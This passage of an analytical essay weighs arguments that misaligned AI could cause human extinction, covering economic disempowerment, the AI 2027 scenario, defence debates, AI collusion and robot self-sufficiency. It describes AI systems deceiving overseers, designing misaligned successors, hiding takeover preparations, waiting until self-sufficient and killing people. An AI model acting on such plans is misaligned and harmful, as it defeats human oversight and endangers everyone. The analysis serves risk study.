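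Salib and Goldstein write that granting or refusing rights would make no difference if an AI could attack while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade: "We are dead either way." They argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, with weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for people to respond. They think even a superintelligence might not meet these conditions.

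They also admit that giving AIs rights could make things worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become much stronger, and attack when people could no longer win. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also withhold rights to privacy and unlimited copying. And people could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that AIs would still lose a lot by attacking. Losing that production would hurt the AIs much more than it hurt people.

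These precautions address the right problem, but they would work best on systems that are not yet much smarter than the regulators. If the precautions fail, the AI has a motive to wait and then attack. The delay could still help, because people would have longer to learn how to align or contain such systems.

### Dying without a seizure

Even if the AI systems never attack anyone and honour every contract, they might still buy up what people need to live. Trade in resources stops once the AIs have bought what they want. After that, as Salib and Goldstein point out, the AIs have an incentive to cooperate only if people's labour remains valuable.

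Take a household that spends 10% of its income on food. Its income rises by 5% a year, but the price of food rises by 15% a year because machines compete for the same land and energy. After $t$ years, the share of its income that it spends on food is

$$0.1 \times \left(\frac{1.15}{1.05}\right)^t$$

which reaches 100% after about 25 years. These rates are invented, but the household's income rises every year and it starves anyway. A household that owned enough farmland would be safe for as long as it kept the land.

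*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, is the best-known account of how humanity might lose its power without a takeover. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, these institutions can function without most people and have less reason to look after them. People also have some direct influence through voting and shopping, but that may weaken too.

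They also think losses in one area would speed up losses in another. Those who profit from automation could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make automation more profitable. This could happen without any AI wanting power or any single step looking alarming. Similarly, governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often listen to them less.

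Kulveit and his co-authors mainly conclude that humanity could be permanently disempowered. They count this as an existential catastrophe, but disempowerment alone would not cause extinction.

A common reply is that an automated economy would be so rich that supporting everyone would cost very little. People could live on dividends, rent, welfare payments and charity, and some would still have jobs in which customers prefer a human, such as childcare. There would plausibly be enough wealth for this, but somebody would have to choose to share it, and most people could no longer bargain by withholding their labour. The oil states suggest that the wealth might or might not be shared, since some have supported their citizens generously and others have left them poor.

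Another reply is that people could use AI advisers to spot the danger and defend their interests. That might work well if the advisers were loyal. But we are assuming that the most capable systems are misaligned, so people would be taking advice from systems like the ones displacing them. Weaker AI tools might still help.

Critics can also point out that a gradual process leaves time to react. A government could reserve farmland for growing food or tax machines to pay everyone an income. Competition between countries would make this harder, because a country that held back its machines might fall behind one that did not. But these measures would still be possible, since countries already tax profitable companies and protect land from development while competing with each other.

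This lawful route to extinction does not require AI to have a motive to seize power. It does not require a weapon either, because people would die from lack of food, water or shelter. Machines would only have to be cheaper than people at nearly all work, not stronger than the rest of the world combined. AI systems would have to start out owning property or running the companies that own it. Resistance would fail politically, because people would not change the laws while they still could.

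Self-sufficiency matters even more here than in a takeover, because as long as machines need some human labour, somebody has to pay those workers enough to live on. Extinction also still depends on the premise of no sparing, which means that no government, charity, rich person or AI system keeps even a small group of people alive.

The route also adds two premises. First, everybody loses what they need to live, even farmers who own their fields, whether through sale, debt, taxes or pollution. Second, starving people go on respecting the property rights of machines. The second premise is very hard to believe, because hungry crowds have often taken food by force, and voters would surely elect governments that promised to confiscate it long before everyone was dead. The AI systems would then have to give way or use force. If they used force, the argument would again depend on their having a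 motive to seize power and on human resistance failing.

Lawful trade could therefore lead to mass poverty and the loss of human control much more easily than to extinction. It could also make a later seizure of power more likely. After decades of buying land, factories and power stations, AI systems might be so sure of winning a fight that even a system with a modest, closed-ended goal would gain by starting one.

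## Could people and other AI systems stop it?

A system that would gain by seizing power could still be stopped, and the premise of failed resistance is that nobody stops it in time. The clearest argument about this premise took place in July 2025, when a critic of a well-known doom scenario accepted nearly everything in it except the ending.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a story, in places month by month, of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and wrote two endings. People keep control in the "slowdown" ending and die in the "race" ending, which goes like this:

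1. In late 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, an invented American company, find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.
2. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, mostly by giving them excellent advice.
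3. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries let AI run huge new industrial zones, which by the end of the year make a million robots a month.
4. In 2029, the two countries make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want everyone to flourish. In fact the two misaligned systems have designed it as a compromise between their own goals.
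5. In mid-2030, people are getting in the way of the robot economy. Consensus-1 kills most of them with engineered diseases and hunts down the survivors with drones.

There is hardly any resistance in this story. Kokotajlo and colleagues date humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control to December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. They chose not to give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything, and they think its plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the story easier to believe, and it also means that resistance fails largely because the people in charge decide not to resist. They could decide otherwise, as they do in the happier ending, which branches off from the same committee vote.

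### Better technology for both sides

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9% in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects slower progress than the AI 2027 scenario describes, but he accepts its technology for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put air filters and sensors in our buildings.

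Against disease, he would combine cleaner indoor air, constant testing and better ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5. Epidemiologists describe a disease's spread by $R_0$, the number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. With all three defences, the number becomes

$$R = \frac{R_0}{4 \times 3 \times 1.5} = \frac{R_0}{18}$$

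and an outbreak dies out if $R$ is below 1. Textbooks usually give measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, an $R_0$ of 12 to 18, so these defences would stop it or very nearly stop it. But Buterin's range for the total reduction is 10 to 20 times, and with a tenfold reduction, a disease with an $R_0$ of 15 would still spread. The factors are guesses, and an intelligent attacker would look for ways around the defences. Buterin also says that the argument does not cover drones the size of mosquitoes, though he thinks it is easier to see how people could defend against those.

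He expects defenders to win eventually at hacking too. An attacker with a private, superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of flaws at first, but once developers have similar tools, they can find the flaws before they release a program. He supports this with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which is weak evidence because it comes from a survey he had a chatbot carry out. He also admits that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field. His better argument uses *AI 2027*, which at one point has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Either those copies could write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, or superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This argument shows that the code could be written, but not that the copies would write it for us.

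To counter persuasion by AI, Buterin would give people AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. When an AI tried to manipulate someone, that person would have an assistant almost as intelligent as the manipulator to help analyze what it said. He doubts that everyone could have such an assistant in time, but equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

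He does not promise that people would win. Even with all these defences, a war fought with engineered diseases would be extremely dangerous. But defences lower an attack's chance of success, and an AI that is already powerful might not risk an attack that is likely to fail even partly. Consensus-1 also has a very good peaceful alternative, because it runs most of industry and governments give it more land when it asks. However, the deterrent works only if a failed attack would leave the system much worse off, and by 2030 the people in the story have few ways left to punish it.

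### Who would build the defences?

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Physical security must be the responsibility of many local authorities that the leading AI does not control. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks the first condition would fail. He accepts that a friendly AI and the company behind it could block any particular attack if they prepared carefully, but he expects that no such AI would exist by then. In his scenario, the leading companies buy, merge with or drive out their competitors in 2028, so nearly all new technology comes from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AI systems. Both systems are misaligned, and they would design the air filters, vaccines and loyal assistants. They could quietly make sure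 that the important ones did not work.

He also distinguishes preventing a sudden massacre, which Buterin's measures might do, from winning a war. To win a war, he says, France would need a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, and it would also have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

Kokotajlo expects that real events would be messier than the scenario, which had to be short and simple. He can imagine a drawn-out war instead of one clean strike, but thinks humanity's position would still be grim because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position. This is a good reason to expect humanity to lose power, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since a long, confused war gives people more chances to hide, adapt or bargain than a surprise attack that kills most of them within hours.

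Researchers Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who joined the discussion, doubted that sabotage would be so easy to hide. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could already list good ways to stop OpenAI from gaining too much unaccountable power, and that most of the best ideas would be things the company is not doing. People do not conclude from this that the company is evil, because there are always innocent explanations.

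Finnveden thought the comparison was wrong. OpenAI can ignore a few non-profits, but it would have to respond if the American government and most of civil society demanded something, and a united company has similar power over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the system and a few junior employees who didn't. So the people in charge have a decent chance of getting defences that work if they are suspicious. Otherwise, they may never find out that the defences are faulty.

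In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots encourage, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead of harmful AI. His example shows that people do not automatically build defences, even when the technology exists. But they often build them after the first harm, which is too late only if that harm is fatal.

### How much does a six-month lead matter?

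Suppose one company has a trustworthy AI that is six months behind the leading AI, which is misaligned. Kokotajlo fears the trustworthy AI would lose, because the stronger system could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

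Davidson answers that a six-month delay seems tolerable, because both a takeover and the defences against it require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Whether he is right depends on how fast the two sides grow. If each side's industry doubles every $d$ months and the weaker side is $L$ months behind, the weaker side has a fraction

$$2^{-L/d}$$

of the leader's industry. *AI 2027* gives its robot economy a doubling time of about a year if it had to manage without trading with people. At that speed, a side that is six months behind has 71% as much industry as the leader, which might be plenty for defence. If the doubling time fell to a month, it would have less than 2%.

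The gap in knowledge could be much wider than the gap in industry. In the scenario, the copies of Agent-5 do a century's worth of thinking in half a year, so a rival with 71% as many robots might still be several decades behind in science. Davidson's argument therefore works best for things people already know how to make, such as air filters, and worst against an invention nobody else has thought of.

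Buterin made much the same point in the 80,000 Hours interview. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead keeps widening. The worst case is a sudden breakthrough that lets whoever finds it first take everything. At the time, he doubted that competitors would stay close to one another. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he says that defence is unrealistic if one side gets so far ahead that nobody else even roughly keeps up. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree more about whether one side will get that far ahead than about what would happen if it did. Davidson and Buterin both see this risk as a reason not to put all AI development into a single project, even a well-meaning one.

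The balance between attack and defence also depends on the attacker's goal. A system might need only one unguarded route to take power, but to kill everyone it would have to defeat every separate group of people, including those whose defences work. Patchy defences that fail to keep humans in power could therefore still save some people's lives.

### Would the AI systems combine?

More than one company may build a superintelligence, and several of the systems may be misaligned. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, opens with a four-way race. Finnveden thinks misaligned systems are less likely to keep each other in check than to work together to overthrow humanity and then divide the spoils, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*.

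GideonF, another commenter, objected that one of the systems might do better by siding with people. Three AIs that defeated humanity would have to share the winnings, but people could offer one of them 80% of everything in return for help against the other two.

We can put rough numbers on this choice. Suppose that $n$ equally strong AIs would succeed together with probability $p$ and then share everything equally. One of them gains by siding with people if

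$$q \times s > \frac{p}{n}$$

where $s$ is the share that people offer and $q$ is the probability that its side wins and people then pay. With three AIs and a 95% chance of success, each can expect about 32% from joining the plot. If the AI would have an even chance of winning alongside people, and was sure that they would pay, they would have to offer it more than 63%. But suppose it informed on the others early, while people could still switch them off, and this raised $q$ to 95%. People would then have to offer only a little over a third. These figures are for a system with an open-ended goal, and one with a closed-ended goal might settle for much less.

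Davidson adds that people have some advantages as partners. They can make offers openly and use courts and laws they already intend to keep. An AI plotting to break the law and deceive its makers gives its fellow plotters little reason to believe its promises. He compares this to revolutions in which the winners turn on each other.

Finnveden agrees that AIs might not join forces, and he favours offering them deals, but he doubts that deals would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks people are unlikely to make AIs a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even if human survival depended on it. He also expects the AIs to find some way to communicate. If they were much cleverer than we are, we might be unable to tell which of them was misaligned when each accused the others. And they might not need to trust each other, because they could arrange the takeover so that each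 still had some bargaining power afterwards.

*AI 2027* describes how two AIs could make a binding deal. They jointly design a successor that will carry out their agreement, then gradually replace themselves with it while each checks that the other is doing the same. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its machines that already run the successor. People can't offer an AI a comparable guarantee. But the method requires the AIs to know how to give a new system exactly the goals they want. Until they can do that, their promises to each other may be no more reliable than their promises to us.

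Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that people could not make a real bargain with a superintelligence. We could not enforce the bargain or check that the system meant to keep it, so the system would betray us as soon as we were no longer useful. If we asked it for tools to hold it to the deal, it would build in flaws that we could not detect.

This is a strong objection to a deal in which people fight alongside one superintelligence and then live under its protection. It is much weaker against rewarding an AI for information. If an AI shows people evidence that another system has tried to copy itself out of its data centre, they can check the logs themselves and switch that system off. They do not have to trust the informer in the long term, and they can keep it under guard too. However, they have to act while they can still understand the evidence and switch systems off.

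There is little direct evidence about this. Hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but they all came from one company. Abram Demski, also replying to Buterin, suspects that even hundreds of AI companies would not produce truly independent systems, because the companies would use similar training methods and data. If he is right, rival AIs might understand each other easily, although systems with similar goals can still compete for the same resources.

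### Would people notice in time?

A more common reply to the failed-resistance premise is that people would see the danger coming and act. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was himself warning of existential risk from AI, mainly because people might misuse it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one."

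*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and colleagues, turns such remarks into what it calls the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would face at least five decisions:

1. whether to build it
2. whether to give up control of the resources it needs
3. whether to automate the whole economy
4. whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
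5. whether to shut it down once it seems dangerous.

Even if people can prevent the disaster by intervening at each of these points, as the argument claims, they might not do so. In *AI 2027*, people reach nearly every one of these points and let the system proceed.

Five checkpoints also give less protection than they seem to, because the same mistake could make people fail at all of them. If people had a 30% chance of stopping the system at each checkpoint, and the chances were independent, it would get past all five only 17% of the time. But if people wrongly believe at the first checkpoint that the system is loyal, they will probably still believe it at the fifth, and the system's chance of getting past all five could be close to 70%.

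Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the last four checkpoints, which come after the superintelligence exists. It could get weapons by hacking, even if nobody gave it any. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage, and it could hide copies of itself in many places in case somebody tried.

All this is plausible for a system that has had time to prepare, but Swoboda and colleagues move too quickly from what a superintelligence could eventually do to what it could do at first. On the day training finishes, the system is in its owner's data centre and no power grid depends on it. Even in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 decides against an open coup at the end of 2027 because people could probably still shut it down. The later checkpoints are useful for a while, though nobody knows for how long.

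Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the first checkpoint, but they see two problems with it. First, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, but new abilities often surprise developers, and the methods for looking inside an AI can mislead them. Second, everyone would have to agree to stop. In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading company joined. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic did voluntarily pause some of its riskier training, but a pause of several weeks at one company is much easier than the lasting, worldwide agreement that would be needed.

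People may also not know who is attacking. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior White House advisers responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. Even OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

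### Fighting an AI that has already spread

If people miss every earlier chance to stop a hostile AI system, they may face one with copies all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear explosions in space to try to disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses, trying to shut down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one.

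Vermeer found serious problems with all three. The pulses would cripple infrastructure that people rely on, other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war, and nobody knows how much equipment they would disable. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is probably impossible, and a partial one would slow the AI down without destroying it. Specialised AI programs looked the most promising, but they are speculative. A program independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also escape human control, while a tightly controlled one might lose. The specialised program could have a big advantage in computing power, though, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

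Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis matters most. These conclusions support the failed-resistance premise, but only for a late stage of the conflict. The paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, as well as attempts to deter the AI or bargain with it. These measures would be most useful early on.

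Another RAND paper is more optimistic, and argues that engineers could design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from attacks by a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not expect this kind of defense to be easy, but points out that if people could reliably stop a superintelligence from doing harm, they would be safe from one that obeyed a terrorist or a dictator as well as from a misaligned one.

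Each of Vermeer's options also makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people's ability to keep fighting. He assumes the hardest case, an AI that can survive and function without human maintainers. An AI that still needed people to repair its servers and run its power stations would be much easier to threaten, because a blackout that killed the technicians or sent them home would eventually shut it down too.

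## Could it keep itself running without people?

An AI that killed the technicians and power-station crews it relied on would soon stop running. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calls killing everyone "suicide" for a system that depends on people as much as today's systems do. The self-sufficiency premise is that the system can run, repair and replace its hardware and energy supply without human labour.

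Hardly anyone disputes that an AI would need to be able to keep itself running without people before it could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, according to The Spectator, and RAND researchers also treat self-sufficiency as a requirement for extinction. Strictly speaking, a system could kill everyone and then break down, either by mistake or because its goal did not require it to last. But this possibility can't support the usual argument, which starts from the premise that the system plans well and wants to preserve itself.

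Ajeya Cotra proposed a test in January 2026 that counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. A system could fail this test and still outlive humanity, since it might last for decades without growing.

### What the hardware depends on

The times in this table are rough guesses, and they assume that everyone stops work at once.

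| What the system needs | What people do | When trouble would start |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations, repair lines, keep the grid balanced | Hours to weeks |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, pipes and fans | Minutes to hours after the first serious fault |
| Transport | Drive trucks, crew ships, load and unload | Days for fuel, longer for most other goods |
| Spare parts | Make them and fit them | Weeks to months |
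| Raw materials | Mine and refine quartz, metals and fuel | When the factories' stocks run out |
| New chips | Run and repair the chip factories | Years |

AI chips, in the last row, have the longest grace period because they work for about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts' figures. They are also the hardest to replace, because each step of making advanced chips can be carried out by only a few companies, scattered around the world.

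Nobody seems to have counted how many people it takes to keep AI running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee for *Asterisk*, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She said she would love to see somebody map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. Tens of millions is about 1% of humanity or less, but those workers also need farmers, doctors and builders.

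The work is hard to concentrate in one place. Lee points out that if the system needs copper from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

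### Would the AI protect the people it needs?

Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would recognise that it depends on us and try to preserve humanity, since people are as important to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. They therefore expect cooperation rather than competition. They accept that a superintelligence might decide to kill us if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, power-station maintenance and cable-laying. But they expect such an economy to take a long time to develop, with a chance for people to step in at each major stage, and they say that robotics is progressing much more slowly than AI.

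The argument is sound, but dependence protects people only while it lasts, and it protects only the people the system depends on. Humans need plants and have still cleared a great deal of forest. A system that needed 50 million workers, and another few hundred million people to support them, would have no reason of this kind to preserve the other seven billion. Even a small dependence would be a reason to avoid extinction, though, because a system that needed a thousand people could not keep running if it killed everyone.

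In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and his co-authors reject the argument because they think it underestimates a superintelligence, which could make money by trading on financial markets, shape public opinion with convincing fakes, and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs infrastructure. These are ways of gaining control of resources, but none of them replaces human labour. A superintelligence with money would still have to hire electricians, and a power station it had hacked would still need people to repair the turbines. The paper gives good reasons to doubt that dependence would keep people in charge, but much weaker reasons to think that a superintelligence could do without them.

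### Waiting

The simplest reply to Richards and colleagues is that the system can behave well until it no longer needs anyone. How long it would have to wait is very uncertain. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks the chance of one within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

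This disagreement makes a big difference to whether waiting is a good plan. Suppose that each year people have a 10% chance of discovering what the system wants, or of replacing it with one that has different goals. The probability that it lasts $t$ years is then

$$0.9^t$$

which is 35% after ten years but only about 0.5% after fifty. The 10% is invented, and a system that secretly designed its own successors, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, could do much better. But developers replace their models often, and a system that expects to be switched off next year can't plan to strike in 2036. It could try to escape or seize power sooner, but it would still have to keep its workers alive.

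If an AI waits until it can keep itself running without people, they have years, perhaps decades, to react. They may not use that time, because a waiting AI looks just like a loyal one. The delay is most useful to people who were going to investigate anyway.

### Would people build the automated economy themselves?

The system might not have to do much while it waited, because companies have their own reasons to replace workers with machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving uses the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, does the job of somebody who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. He expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. Cotra likewise doubts that regulation or habit would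 delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work.

Lee's best objection is that full automation may not be profitable. It is often cheapest to have a specialised robot do 95 to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to the machine. Binder argues that if people still have to do a fraction $h$ of the work, the same workforce can support an economy $1/h$ times as large. With one task in 20 left to people, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This means that a few unautomated tasks need not prevent enormous growth, but it does not answer Lee's objection, because the economy would still stop if the workers died.

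Binder expects that by the time the machine economy has grown that much, it will have learned to do the last tasks. This is plausible, especially with a superintelligence working on the problem. A misaligned superintelligence would also have a reason to automate jobs that are unprofitable to automate, and people might see that as a warning sign.

The robots of 2026 are a long way from being able to keep an AI running without people. Manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra accepts that these are not very useful yet. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are unreliable in unfamiliar places.

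People disagree about whether robots are limited mainly by their brains or their bodies. If it is mainly their brains, as Cotra suspects, a superintelligence could solve much of the problem with new software. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that bodies matter too. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, whereas one of Unitree's robot hands has 94 sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, but a leading robot hand can lift only 4 kg. Better hands require new materials, and engineers have to test how those materials hold up under months of hard use because simulations can't fully predict it.

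Binder replies that amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. A reader of the Inference Magazine article adds that people learn to operate such a machine within hours, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. These are good answers about dexterity, but they don't address Lee's other worry, durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week needs other robots to repair it, and those break down too. Lee once thought that sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, would soon be everywhere. They already worked well then, but six years later they still aren't everywhere.

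### How fast could robots multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how physical production might take off after AI has automated thinking. Their paper, a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, has three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. By making workers and firms more productive and moving office workers into manual jobs, it might raise physical output about tenfold.
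2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
3. Very small machines take over, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

For the second stage, they use two methods to estimate how long the world's robots would take to double in number. The first starts from American factories, which own buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they add each year, so they would need about two years to produce their own value. Better management by AI might bring this below a year. The second method asks how soon a robot would earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but new factories are expensive, and building them in a hurry costs even more, which raises the estimate to around a year. They give roughly a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The number of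 robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Binder used American government records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He calculated that such an economy could double about once a year if machines did all the work and nearly all the output went into more machines, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. This is less independent support than it seems, because Binder was one of two people who suggested Davidson and Hadshar's first method to them.

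Some simple arithmetic shows how much the doubling time matters. Suppose it would take 50 million robots to replace the people AI depends on, and that the world starts with 100,000. That is nine doublings:

| How fast the robots double | Time to reach 50 million |
|---|---|
| Every six years | 54 years |
| Every year | 9 years |
| Every year at first, and twice as fast after every third doubling | about 5 years |

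The last row uses Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of how quickly robots would get cheaper if they followed the same learning curve as the whole economy. The range is close to the gap between Cotra's forecast and Lee's. The early doublings could be faster, since companies could convert existing factories. Binder thinks production could go from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years of the arrival of AI that can do all human cognitive work.

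*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the number of robots might double within months even at the start, and that industry could later grow as fast as fruit flies multiply if robots could copy themselves that quickly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests a slower transition because it assumes that physical work needs vastly more computing power than office work. In its worked example, machines take over cognitive tasks after about 11.5 years and physical tasks after about 92. But the example assumes that computing power grows by only about 20% a year. If it doubled every year, machines would take over physical tasks after about 27 years.

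All these estimates depend on the assumptions behind their inputs. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. Rising robot sales do not settle that question either. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes growth in factories that people organise from robots building robots, which is still hypothetical.

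Growth on this scale would be hard to miss, because people would see the power stations and factories going up. Even in Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time, so people would have time to react, but they would also be getting richer. The third stage could give much less warning if it came early. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots by inventing microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves, but Lee suspects this would take decades.

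### Keeping some people at work

A system could also seize power before it was self-sufficient and force people to keep working. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the decisions and workers wear cameras and are told exactly what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra thinks a few thousand people and millions of robots might be enough, while Lee thinks the system would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

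This would make a takeover possible sooner and leave people less time to prevent one. It would also delay extinction, because the workers would have to stay alive until robots could replace them, and until then they could resist. Somebody who maintains a chip factory has many chances to damage it, and would have little to lose after learning that the robots were being built to replace everyone. But a superintelligence that watched every worker's hands through a camera would be hard to fool. A smaller workforce would be easier to watch and easier to recruit from volunteers.

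### Living off what people leave behind

The system might need only enough working computers to run on while it built the rest of the supply chain. Suppose that 10 million advanced chips still worked after humans died out, and the system used 100,000 at a time. If each lasted five years, the stock would in principle last 500 years. Chips also deteriorate in storage, so the real figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, but the system might need only a few decades. It could get electricity from a dam or some solar farms, and improve its own code to get more out of the same hardware.

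The AI would then need only enough robots to maintain a few sites, perhaps thousands instead of tens of millions. It would not have to recreate the rest of our economy, since machines don't need restaurants or clothes. Karnofsky suggested in *Weak point in most important century*, on Cold Takes, that explosive growth might require automating only a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels, and robots for mining and manufacturing.

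This is the strongest objection to the idea that people are safe until machines can do everything. The system could attack years before the economy was fully automated. People might get no useful warning, because its preparations might look like an ordinary company buying robots and spare parts for a remote data centre.

It would be a gamble, however. The system would be running on perhaps a hundredth of the chips, so it would have much less thinking power for solving problems that had never been solved without human labour. It couldn't rehearse, and the lack of a single part that it could neither make nor find might shut it down for good. The attack would also have to leave the dam, the data centre and the stores undamaged. A careful planner could reduce these risks with little effort by keeping a few thousand engineers and miners alive until its machines had built their first working chip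 factory.

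## Do means exist that would kill everyone?

A misaligned superintelligence that could keep itself running without people would still need a way to kill everyone, including people on remote islands and in mountain villages. Takeover stories usually explain this step only briefly, with a new disease or a swarm of tiny machines. In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which is mostly about whether anything could kill everyone.

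Michael Vermeer, who also wrote RAND's paper on fighting a rogue AI, described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Success meant killing every person, not just nearly everyone or causing civilisation to collapse. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. The researchers then tried to disprove this by considering how an AI might use three technologies: nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

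The word "conclusively" makes this hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that might well kill everyone doesn't refute it unless someone can show that it would. So AI might still have been dangerous enough to cause extinction even if the team had found nothing to refute the hypothesis, though it did find something.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

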